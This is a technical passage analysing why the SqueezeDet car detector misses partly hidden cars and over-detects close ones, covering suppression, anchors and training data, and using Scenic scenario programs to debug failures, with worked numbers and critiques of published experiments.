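Chance in training does not explain SqueezeDet's lower recall on overlap images, so something in the detector or its training must cause it to miss the farther car. There are three plausible explanations. Non-maximum suppression may delete a good box for the farther car because it overlaps the nearer car's box. The two cars may compete for the same anchor in training, so the network learns from only one. Or the training images may include too few half-hidden cars for the network to recognize one.

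### From an anchor to a box

Wu and colleagues give the formulas that turn an anchor and the network's four corrections into a predicted box. For the horizontal direction, the predicted centre x and width w are

x = xₐ + wₐ × δx

w = wₐ × exp(δw)

where xₐ and wₐ belong to the anchor and δx and δw are the corrections. The vertical direction works the same way.

The farther car in the earlier examples is 26 metres away, and its full box is 57 pixels wide and 21 high in the resized image. If the closest anchor is 60 pixels wide and its centre is 8 pixels too far right, the network needs to output δx = −8/60 = −0.13 and δw = ln(57/60) = −0.05. During training, the program calculates these corrections from the labelled box and penalizes the squared difference between them and the network's output.

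### One responsible anchor per car

For each labelled car, the training program finds the anchor with the largest IoU with the car's box and makes it responsible for the car. Only responsible anchors receive feedback on box position and class. One pass over a training set of 1,000 two-car images therefore gives the network 2,000 examples of what a car looks like and where its edges are.

The confidence score gets feedback at every anchor, with very different weights. If an image has N labelled objects and A anchors, and γ is the predicted confidence, the penalties are

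responsible anchor: (75 / N) × (γ − IoU)²

every other anchor: (100 / (A − N)) × γ²

The IoU in the first line is between the anchor's current predicted box and the labelled box, so a responsible anchor's confidence score should match how well its box fits, and every other anchor's score should be zero. With two cars and the 15,048 anchors of Wu and colleagues' images, the first weight is 37.5 and the second is about 0.0066, so the same error adds more than 5,000 times as much to the loss at a responsible anchor as at any other.

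These weights push the network towards reporting a car when the image is ambiguous. Suppose it cannot distinguish between a group of similar-looking anchors, of which 1 in 1,000 is responsible for a car. The penalty is then smallest if every anchor in the group gets a confidence score equal to 85% of the IoU that the responsible one would reach. At 1 in 10,000, the best score is still 36% of that IoU. This helps explain why SqueezeDet produces clusters of boxes and needs a step to thin them out. It also means that half-hidden cars do not get a low score merely because road and sky are so much more common.

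A poorly fitting box gets a lower score. If the network's boxes for half-hidden cars reach an IoU of only 0.6, training pushes their confidence towards 0.6, even when a car is certainly there. At test time, SqueezeDet multiplies the confidence by the probability of the most likely class. Wu and colleagues give the example of a box with confidence 0.75 and a probability of 0.8 for "car", which gets a final score of 0.6.

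### Can two cars need the same anchor?

Two cars can be matched to the same anchor in training if it has the largest IoU with both. That anchor would then have to output two different sets of corrections, but it can output only one. Wu and colleagues do not describe a rule for this case. A training program could give the second car the unassigned anchor with the next-largest IoU.

Such a clash is very unlikely in the overlap program. The farther car is at least 1.25 metres to the side and at most about 32 metres away, so the centres of the two full boxes are at least 29 pixels apart in the resized image with the 80-degree view. The grid points are about 17 pixels apart, so the boxes have different nearest grid points. If the labels cover only the visible part of the farther car, the centre of its box is even farther from the nearer car.

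The two-car program can put one car directly behind the other. If the cars' directions from the camera are independent, their box centres fall in the same grid column in about 1 image in 75, and somewhat more often on a narrow road. In most of these images, the nearer car hides nearly all of the farther one, so losing one car's training signal does little harm. Counting the exact number of cases where the two cars compete for the same anchor requires only the labels and the anchor shapes.

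### The limit of 64 boxes

SqueezeDet keeps only its 64 top-ranked boxes for suppression, which compares boxes in pairs. This cuts the number of pairs from about 113 million, for all 15,048 boxes, to 2,016. A good box for the farther car is dropped before suppression if 64 others rank above it.

A nearer car 20 metres away covers about seven grid points in the resized image. With nine anchors each, these produce 63 boxes, which would almost fill the list if they all outranked the farther car's best box. At 10 metres, the car covers about 28 grid points, which have 252 anchors. Most of these anchors have the wrong shape for the car and should score low, so the nearer car would keep all of the farther car's boxes off the list only in an unusual image.

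Wu and colleagues measured how much the limit reduces recall on the KITTI road images. They sorted all predicted boxes by confidence and calculated recall for the top 8, then for larger sets up to all 15,048. Recall was just over 80% with the top 64 boxes and 91% with all of them. The difference of about 10 points is large, but it covers cars, cyclists and pedestrians in real traffic, where an image can contain many more than two objects.

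### A suppression example with numbers

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Fremont and colleagues give the IoU above which suppression deletes a box. *explain hyperparameters*, a guide to the settings of a SqueezeDet retraining program, lists 0.4 as an example value. The guide's other example values, such as 64 boxes and loss weights of 75 and 100, match those of Wu and colleagues, so 0.4 is a reasonable assumption.

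The hardest placement that the overlap program allows at the example distances puts the nearer car at 20 metres and the farther one 6 metres behind it and 1.25 metres to the side. In the resized image, the nearer car's full box is 74 by 27 pixels and the farther car's is 57 by 21. The farther car's box runs from 44 to 101 pixels right of the nearer box's left edge. The tops of the boxes line up, so they share 30 × 21 = 630 pixels and together cover 2,565. Their IoU is 0.25, which differs from the earlier geometry's 0.24 only because of rounding to whole pixels.

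If the network draws both boxes accurately, suppression keeps both. The table adds two cases in which one box is wrong. Throughout the table, the nearer car's box is assumed to have the higher score.

| Case | Nearer car's box | Farther car's box | IoU of the two boxes | Result at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 0 to 74 | 44 to 101 | 0.25 | Both stay |
| Farther car's box starts too far left | 0 to 74 | 24 to 101 | 0.41 | Farther car's box deleted |
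| Nearer car's box spans both cars | 0 to 101 | 44 to 101 | 0.44 | Farther car's box deleted |

Every box in the table has an IoU of more than 0.7 with its own car's label, so each would count as a correct detection if it reached the final output. In the two cases where a box is deleted, the image has one correct box and one missed car, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. The two-car experiment showed the same pattern, with many missed cars and hardly any false boxes.

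The second case requires an error of 20 pixels, about a third of the farther car's width. Such an error is plausible when the nearer car hides the left half of the farther one and the network must estimate the position of the hidden edge. At a threshold of 0.5, suppression would keep both boxes in all three pairs, and the left edge would have to be off by at least 32 pixels before suppression deleted the box.

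Even for two flat vehicles 2.6 metres wide, about the width of a lorry, the IoU of accurate boxes reaches only 0.35 at the smallest offset. At the example distances, both would have to look about 3.3 metres wide to reach 0.4. An ordinary car looks that wide when it is angled about 18 degrees to the line of sight, because part of its side comes into view. The camera sees 40 degrees to either side, so such views should be fairly common. But at that apparent width, the nearer car hides about three quarters of the farther one in the flat model, and the detector might miss the farther car anyway.

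The outcome also depends on the training labels. A network trained on labels that outline only the visible part of a car would draw the farther box from pixel 74 to 101. That box would touch the nearer car's box without overlapping it, so suppression would be unlikely to delete it.

### What the experiments support

The mixtures support the third explanation, a shortage of half-hidden cars, because recall on the overlap set rose by 8 points with no change to the network, its anchors or its suppression rule. By the earlier rough estimates, the 30% mixture raised the share of training cars that were partly hidden from about 7% to 19%. This share determines how much the network adapts to half-hidden cars, because a responsible anchor has the same weight in training whether or not its car is fully visible.

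The 8-point gain is also evidence against anchor competition. If overlapping cars often needed the same anchor, more overlap images would have caused more clashes, and the gain would be hard to explain.

Better recall after training on extra overlap images does not rule out suppression. The extra images can help in two ways: the network may start to recognize cars it used to miss, or it may place tighter boxes on cars it already recognized. In the second case of the table, moving the left edge one pixel to the right lowers the IoU to 0.40, the suppression threshold, and moving it a few more pixels keeps the box from being suppressed. Better training would then have fixed a failure caused by suppression. A car recovered in either way raises recall by the same amount, and Fremont and colleagues report recall only for the detector's final output, so the two effects can't be separated using the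 published scores.

### Measuring where the box disappears

A tester with saved networks can tell the explanations apart by recording recall after every step. For each missed car, the tester looks for the last step that still had a box with class "car" and an IoU above 0.5 with that car's label.

| What happens to the missed car's good boxes | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| There are none, or they rank far below the top 64 | The network does not recognize the car | More overlap images or a larger network |
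| The best one ranks just below the top 64 | The limit on boxes | Keep 128 or more |
| Suppression deletes the last one | Too much overlap with another box | Softer suppression |
| One survives but scores below the confidence cut-off | Low confidence | A lower cut-off, at the cost of more false boxes |

A box's rank matters because thousands of boxes cover each image, and one of them may fit a car by accident. A well-fitting box at rank 5,000 is therefore no evidence that the network detected the car.

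To measure how many cars are lost to suppression alone, the tester can assign each of the 64 boxes to the labelled car it overlaps most and run suppression separately for each car, so that a box can only delete others on the same car. Recall under this rule is close to the best that any improved suppression step could achieve. If the rule recovered 40 of the 143 cars that the detector missed without overlap training, for example, recall would rise from 82.1% to 87.1%, and the remaining 103 misses would have other causes.

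Running the same test on the networks from the 0% and 30% mixtures would show how the overlap images helped. If the network learned from them to recognize half-hidden cars, recall before suppression should rise by about as much as recall after it. If the images mainly made the boxes fit more closely, recall before suppression should hardly change, and suppression should delete fewer boxes.

A quicker check is to raise the suppression threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 without retraining. If recall on the overlap set rose sharply, suppression would be the most likely cause. Precision would probably also fall, because some duplicate boxes on clearly visible cars would remain.

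### Changing the detector

Wu and colleagues tried several versions of SqueezeDet on KITTI. Two of the changes are relevant to overlapping cars, a finer grid relative to the cars and more anchors at each grid point. The mean AP in the table is the average over three classes and three difficulty levels.

| Version | Mean AP | AP on hard car cases | Recall with all boxes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeDet | 76.7 | 73.9 | 91% |
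| Images enlarged 1.5 times | 72.4 | not reported | 95% |
| Images reduced to 0.75 times | 73.2 | not reported | 90% |
| 16 anchors per grid point instead of 9 | 66.9 | not reported | not reported |
| SqueezeDet+, a larger network | 80.4 | 78.9 | 92% |

Enlarging the images gives each car more grid points, and the detector produced a matching box for more objects when Wu and colleagues tried it. But its mean AP fell, perhaps partly because they had to halve the number of images per training step. Adding more anchors made the scores much worse. Neither change is a promising way to keep the detector from losing cars.

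The larger network scored only 0.2 points higher than SqueezeDet on KITTI's easy cars, but 5 points higher on the hard ones, which include heavily hidden cars. Wu and colleagues describe the same anchors and suppression step for both networks, so SqueezeDet loses some of the hard cars because it recognizes them poorly or misplaces their boxes. The larger network is more than three times the size of SqueezeDet and processes 32.1 images a second, only just above the rate of a standard camera.

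According to *Soft-NMS* (2017), researchers had used suppression for almost 50 years, first to thin out detected edges and later to detect faces and other objects. Soft-NMS lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. In its simplest form, it multiplies the score by 1 − IoU.

In the example with the misplaced left edge, suppose the farther car's box has a score of 0.70. Its IoU of 0.41 with the nearer car's box reduces that score to 0.41. A duplicate box on the nearer car, 6 pixels out of place and with a score of 0.81, has an IoU of 0.85 with the best box, so its score drops to 0.12. With a confidence cut-off of 0.3, the detector would keep the farther car and remove the duplicate, whereas ordinary suppression with an IoU threshold of 0.4 would delete both.

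The method needs no extra training. *Soft-NMS* reports noticeable gains in AP for the leading detectors of the time on the photo benchmarks PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. But AP gives credit for correct boxes with low scores, so a higher AP does not guarantee higher recall at a fixed score cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 would lose the farther car again. Soft-NMS also cannot recover a car that never had a good box.

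Some later detectors have no suppression step. DETR, which researchers at Facebook published in 2020, matches each labelled object with exactly one prediction during training and trains the other predictions toward "no object". The network thus learns to avoid duplicates, and no fixed rule stops it from returning two boxes that overlap heavily. This removes one way of losing the farther car, but such a detector still has to recognize a half-hidden car, so it could show the same drop in recall if its training images included few such cars.

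Fremont and colleagues tested only SqueezeDet on the overlap scenes, so their scores do not show how much of the problem remains in a current detector. Anyone testing a current detector should first check that its training labels match the game's labels in boxing either the whole car or only the visible part. A mismatch can make a good box count as a miss, whichever suppression method the detector uses.

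## Generalizing one failed image into a class of scenes

The debugging experiment in the Scenic paper starts from an image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, that SqueezeDet detected as three cars. This image has no overlapping cars, but the method would also work for an image where SqueezeDet missed one.

### The generic model and the failed scene

The detector in this experiment was the generic model. Fremont and colleagues wrote four scenarios with one, two, three and four cars in front of the camera car, requiring only that every car face within 10 degrees of the road direction. They generated 1,000 images from each scenario and trained SqueezeDet on all 4,000 for 10,000 steps, or about 50 passes over the images. They tested it on 200 new images, 50 from each scenario.

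In the failed image, the detector returned one correct box and two false ones, so precision was 1/3 and recall 1. The appendix of the journal article gives the scene as a program:

```
param time = 12 * 60
param weather = 'EXTRASUNNY'

ego = EgoCar at -628.7878 @ -540.6067, facing -359.1691 deg

Car at -625.4444 @ -530.7654, facing 8.2872 deg,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color CarColor.byteToReal([187, 162, 157])

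mutate
```

The first two lines set the time to noon (given in minutes after midnight) and the weather to very sunny. The next statements fix the position and heading of both cars, and the model and colour of the car in view. Without the last line, the program reproduces the failed scene exactly.

The coordinates put the car about 9.8 metres ahead of the camera car and 3.5 metres to its right. Its heading is 27 degrees off the line of sight, so the camera sees its back and its left side. If the car is 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, it is roughly 320 pixels wide in the resized image, a quarter of the image's width, and covers about 80 of SqueezeDet's grid points. That leaves room for several boxes that overlap little. A false box entirely inside the correct one has an IoU with it equal to the ratio of their areas, so at a suppression threshold of 0.4 it would survive if it covered less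 than 40% of the correct box. Fremont and colleagues look for the features of the scene that trigger the failure and do not investigate this mechanism.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Each variant of the program keeps most of the scene fixed and lets one or two features vary. To vary the car's model and colour, a tester deletes the two `with` phrases, and the library's defaults take over. To vary the background, the camera car needs a random place on the map, and the other car has to keep its position relative to the camera. The paper does not print that variant, but it could look like this:

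```
ego = EgoCar
Car offset by 3.49 @ 9.79, facing 7.46 deg relative to ego,
    with model CarModel.models['DOMINATOR'],
    with color CarColor.byteToReal([187, 162, 157])
```

The `mutate` line in the printed program adds random noise instead. Because it names no object, it moves and turns both the camera car and the other car. The cars' colours change too, because the definition of `Car` in the source code of Scenic's game library includes a colour mutator.

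Fremont and colleagues generated 150 images from each variant and ran the generic model on them without retraining it. If precision stays low when a feature varies, the failure does not depend on that feature, but if precision rises a lot, the feature's original value contributed to the failure.

The table gives the results for all nine variants, in percent. Its last column is not from the paper. Each image has one car, so precision is 1/2 for an image with one extra box and 1/3 for an image with two. The mean precision therefore sets a minimum for the mean number of extra boxes.

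| Round | What varied | Precision | Recall | Extra boxes per image, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and colour | 80.3 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Background | 50.5 | 99.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Small noise in position and heading | 62.8 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1 | 99.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Any position, same apparent angle | 58.9 | 98.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Any position and any angle | 67.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
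| 2 | Background, model and colour | 61.3 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Staying close, varying model | 58.6 | 100 | 0.7 |

The detector failed by drawing extra boxes. It almost never missed the car, with a recall of 99.3%, or one miss in 150 images.

After the first round, Fremont and colleagues concluded that car model and colour mattered most, local position and angle less, and background least, and they planned the second round to check this. When the background already varied, letting the model and colour vary too raised precision from 50.5% to 61.3%, which they took as confirmation. Letting the angle vary for cars at any position raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%, so the angle seemed to matter too. Precision was still only 53.1% when the cars moved but stayed close to the camera, which suggested that closeness was the important part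 of position.

The third round tested closeness directly. At the same apparent angle, precision was 52.4% for close cars and 58.9% for cars at any distance. Among close cars, varying the car model raised precision from 53.1% to 58.6%, which the group judged to be a small effect. They concluded that car model, closeness and view angle all contributed to the failure.

### Where the inferences are weak

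The data hardly support treating closeness as an effect while treating the car model as negligible among close cars. The first claim rests on a precision difference of 6.5 points and the second on one of 5.5 points. With 150 images per variant, each precision score has a sampling error of roughly 2 points, and a difference between two scores has an error of about 3, so both differences are about 2 standard errors. The error estimate assumes that a fifth of the images have no extra box and the rest have one or two in equal numbers.

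The features also interact. Four of the precision scores fit into a table that the paper does not draw:

| | Original model and colour | Random model and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 33.3 (the failed image) | 80.3 |
| Random background | 50.5 | 61.3 |

Changing the car's model and colour raised precision by 47 points at the original place but by only 10.8 at random places. Changing the background raised precision by 17.2 points for the original car but lowered it by 19 points for random cars. The background therefore matters a good deal, contrary to the ranking after the first round. At the original place, the detector seems to do well on most cars but poorly on the original model in its original colour.

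The angle made a difference of 8.6 points in precision for cars at any position. Among close cars, precision was 53.1% when position varied and 52.4% when the apparent angle was also fixed. If the first variant left the angle free, as the labels suggest, the angle made almost no difference for close cars.

The 33.3%, unlike the other figures, comes from one image that the group selected because the detector failed on it. Almost any change to a scene chosen this way will improve the average score. A better baseline would be the generic model's precision on ordinary one-car images, which the paper does not report separately. Its precision on the mixed test set of one to four cars was 83.1%, so the 80.3% for random car models and colours is close to normal.

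All nine scores also come from one trained network. Another network trained on the same 4,000 images might draw a single box on this car and fail on a different one. Testing eight separately trained networks on the failed scene would show whether the failure comes from the training set or from one training run.

### Retraining on close cars

Fremont and colleagues then used their conclusions to change the training set. They narrowed the generic model's one-car scenario so that the car was close to the camera. They let the car model vary because it had seemed unimportant for close cars and because fixing it might cause overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training images. A second scenario also required a shallow view angle.

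Neither program appears in the paper. The first could be as short as this, with an invented limit of 10 metres:

```
tilt = (-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = EgoCar with roadDeviation tilt
close = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
require (distance to close) <= 10
```

On open ground, a ninth of the area in the 30-metre field of view is within 10 metres of the camera. By that estimate, about 1,100 of the 10,000 cars in the generic training set were that close, and 400 new images would increase that number by about a third.

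The group replaced 400 of the one-car images, 10% of the training set, with images from one of the new scenarios and trained again. For comparison, they did the same with 400 altered copies of the failed image. They cropped 10% to 20% from each side of the copies, blurred them by varying amounts and mirrored half of them. This is classical augmentation, a common way to enlarge a small set of images. They doubled the test set to 400 images to make small differences easier to see.

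The last two columns below are rough conversions that are not in the paper. They assume 100 test images for each number of cars, or 1,000 cars in total, and pool all the boxes.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall | False boxes | Missed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 | 191 | 73 |
| Classical augmentation | 78.7 | 92.1 | 249 | 79 |
| Close car | 87.4 | 91.6 | 132 | 84 |
| Close car at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 | 175 | 79 |

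Close cars raised precision by 4.5 points, or about 59 fewer false boxes, but lowered recall by 1.1 points, or about 11 more missed cars. Fremont and colleagues emphasize the drop in false boxes and do not discuss the lost recall. This may not be a good trade for a driving system, since missing a car can be worse than detecting one that isn't there.

They presume that classical augmentation hurt because the network overfitted to slight variations of one picture. That is plausible, since a tenth of the training set shows the same car in the same place. This repetition also makes the baseline easier to beat than one made by cropping, mirroring and blurring 400 different training images. For the shallow-angle scenario too, they suggest that the network overfitted, in that case to a narrow range of angles.

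The paper reports no repeated runs for this test, and its table has no ± figures, unlike those for the overlap experiments. In the two-car experiment, the ± on precision was between 0.5 and 2.5 points. If a single run here has a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 to 3.5 points. The 4.5-point gain is then 1.3 to 3.2 standard deviations, so it is likely but not certain to be real. The 1.1-point gain from the shallow-angle images and all the changes in recall could easily be noise. The starting precision also differs by 3 points between the September 2018 manuscript and the conference paper, though the two should match.

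The paper also gives no score for the retrained networks on the nine variants or the failed image. The overall gain shows that the detector returned fewer false boxes, but not that the boxes it stopped returning were on close cars. Testing the retrained networks on the nine variants would have checked this directly and required no new images.

### Applying the procedure to a missed overlapping car

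The Scenic papers do not apply this procedure to a missed car. To do so, a tester can start with an image from the overlap test set in which the detector finds the nearer car but misses the farther one. The best choice is a scene that most of several trained networks get wrong.

The following program describes an invented scene of this kind in the conference paper's notation. The names `x0`, `y0` and `h0` stand for the camera car's saved coordinates and heading.

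```
param time = 12 * 60
param weather = 'CLEAR'

ego = EgoCar at x0 @ y0, facing h0 deg

near = Car offset by 0 @ 20, facing 0 deg relative to ego,
    with model CarModel.models['ASEA'],
    with color CarColor.byteToReal([150, 150, 150])

far = Car beyond near by 1.5 @ 6, facing 0 deg relative to ego,
    with model CarModel.models['BLISTA'],
    with color CarColor.byteToReal([60, 60, 60])
```

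In the flat-car model with cars 2 metres wide, the nearer car hides 40% of the farther one. Each variant changes only the lines shown, and dots mark the unchanged parts of a statement.

**Hidden share.** The sideways offset controls how much of the farther car the camera can see:

```
far = Car beyond near by (0.75, 2.5) @ 6, ...
```

At these distances, the car ranges from 78% hidden to fully visible. The tester can sort the images by offset to see where the detector starts to find the car. Scenic's visibility check doesn't help set how much of the car is hidden. According to Scenic's *Visibility System*, an object counts as visible if a single ray reaches it, so a car that is 95% hidden can pass.

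**Colour.** Deleting the last line of the `far` statement gives the farther car a random colour from the library's default distribution. A second version gives both cars the same colour, in case the detector merges two cars that look alike:

```
far = Car beyond near by 1.5 @ 6, ..., with color near.color
```

**Distance.** Moving both cars away from the camera at a fixed offset would also change the hidden share, because the nearer car blocks a wider angle when it is close. The offset has to shrink as the distance grows:

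```
d = (10, 22)
near = Car offset by 0 @ d, ...
far = Car beyond near by (1.2 + 6 / d) @ 6, ...
```

This keeps the share at 40% in the flat-car model. The offset is 1.8 metres when the nearer car is 10 metres away and 1.5 metres when it is 20 metres away, as in the original scene.

**Background.** The camera car moves to a random point on the road, and the other two move with it:

```
ego = EgoCar
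```

Scenic rejects every place where one of the cars would leave the road, so the accepted backgrounds come mostly from straight stretches at least 26 metres long.

The set should also include a control scene, in which the tester deletes the nearer car and keeps the farther one in its original place with `far = Car offset by 1.5 @ 26, ...`. If the detector still misses the farther car, the overlap did not cause the miss.

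The tester should record the share of images in which the detector finds the farther car, rather than precision. This share is zero for the original scene by construction. With 150 images per variant, the sampling error is up to 4 percentage points for each share and up to 6 for the difference between two variants. With 400 images, these limits fall to 2.5 and 3.5 points.

To detect interactions like the one between car and background, the tester can run every combination of the four features, each either fixed or free. This gives 16 programs. One is the original scene, so the other 15 need 2,250 images at 150 each. The effect of colour, for example, is the average difference between the eight programs with a free colour and the eight with a fixed one. The tester can also check whether that effect holds whatever share of the car is hidden.

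Suppose varying the farther car's colour makes the detector find it much more often, but varying the background makes little difference. The next training scenario would be the overlap program with a dark farther car and random backgrounds. A fair comparison would replace the same number of training images with images from the ordinary overlap program, because the broader scenario helped more than the narrower one in the close-car experiment.

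### Letting a program search for the rules

Writing variants by hand gets slower as the number of features grows. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated the search in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, using SqueezeDet, Scenic and Grand Theft Auto V.

They trained the detector on 10,000 game images with one to four cars. They then wrote four Scenic programs for difficult traffic situations, each with a fixed place and heading for the camera car. From each program they generated 950 images for finding rules and another 950 for testing them. For every image they kept the features that Scenic had sampled, such as time, weather, positions, headings, models and colours, and added computed features such as the distance to the camera car.

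The next step was to label each image as a success or a failure with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An image counted as a success if its F1 score was above 0.8. With two cars, one missed car gives 0.67 and one extra box gives exactly 0.8, so only a perfect result passes. With four cars, one missed car gives 0.86, which passes.

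Kim and colleagues used two methods to find rules that separate failures from successes. A decision tree splits all the images by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The anchors method starts from one image and looks for a short list of conditions under which the outcome nearly always stays the same. This requires testing many variations of the scene, so to avoid rendering each one, the group trained a fast model to predict success or failure from the features. They also tried adding information about which neurons in one layer of the network were active. This improved the rules for successes but tended to make the rules for failures worse.

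The group then added a rule to the Scenic program as constraints and generated 500 new images to see how often the detector failed. The table gives the best failure rule for each situation.

| Situation | Failures before | Failures with the rule | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car jutting over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Within 8.84 m, one particular model, a limit on one map coordinate |
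| Two cars, one hiding the other | 27.7% | 44.9% | First car closer than 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather but "neutral" |
| Three cars merging into the lane, with sun glare | 38.3% | 83.4% | "Neutral" weather, before 8:00, limits on one car's heading and another's colour |
| Four cars, one cutting in | 10.4% | 57.3% | Particular models for three cars, limits on two cars' colours |

The rules for successes also worked. For the car on the traffic island, a single condition, equivalent to a distance of more than 11 metres, raised the share of successes from 65.3% to 89.4%. The detector did worse on closer cars, which Kim and colleagues call counter-intuitive. In the nine variants, close cars also got more extra boxes.

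Scenes that match the failure rules fail often, but the rules cover only a small share of all failures. On the held-out images, their recall was very low, and in some cases zero. The rule for four cars is the clearest case. With 14 car models, a random scene has the three that the rule requires about once in 2,700 tries. On average, fewer than one of the 950 images used to find rules would meet even that part of the rule. Such a rule is useful for generating failures, but it is a poor summary of why the detector fails.

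The second situation includes partly hidden cars, and its failure rate rose the least. Its program puts the second car 2 to 3 metres to the side of the first and 1 to 3 metres in front of or behind it, so many of the pairs probably stand side by side. By contrast, the Berkeley overlap program puts the second car at least 4 metres behind the first. The printed program for the second situation also gives the cars' deviation from the road direction as `(-10, 10)` without `deg`. Scenic measures angles in radians, so unless this is a misprint, the cars could point in any direction.

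Kim and colleagues suspect that pedestrians also contributed to the weak rules in this situation. The game placed pedestrians not specified in the Scenic program near the camera, and the detector often misidentified them as cars. No feature recorded the pedestrians, so no rule could include them. The features the group lists also don't include how much of a car is hidden, so the search could not have found a rule such as "fails when more than 40% is hidden".

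To adapt the method to missed overlapping cars, a tester could generate scenes with the overlap program, include the computed share of the farther car that is hidden among the features, and label each scene by whether the detector found that car, since an F1 score mixes missed cars with false boxes. Failures would be common enough to learn from. The Berkeley detector, trained without overlap images, missed up to 143 farther cars in 400 overlap images, so a sample of 950 would contain up to about 340 failures, roughly as many as in the traffic-island scenes.
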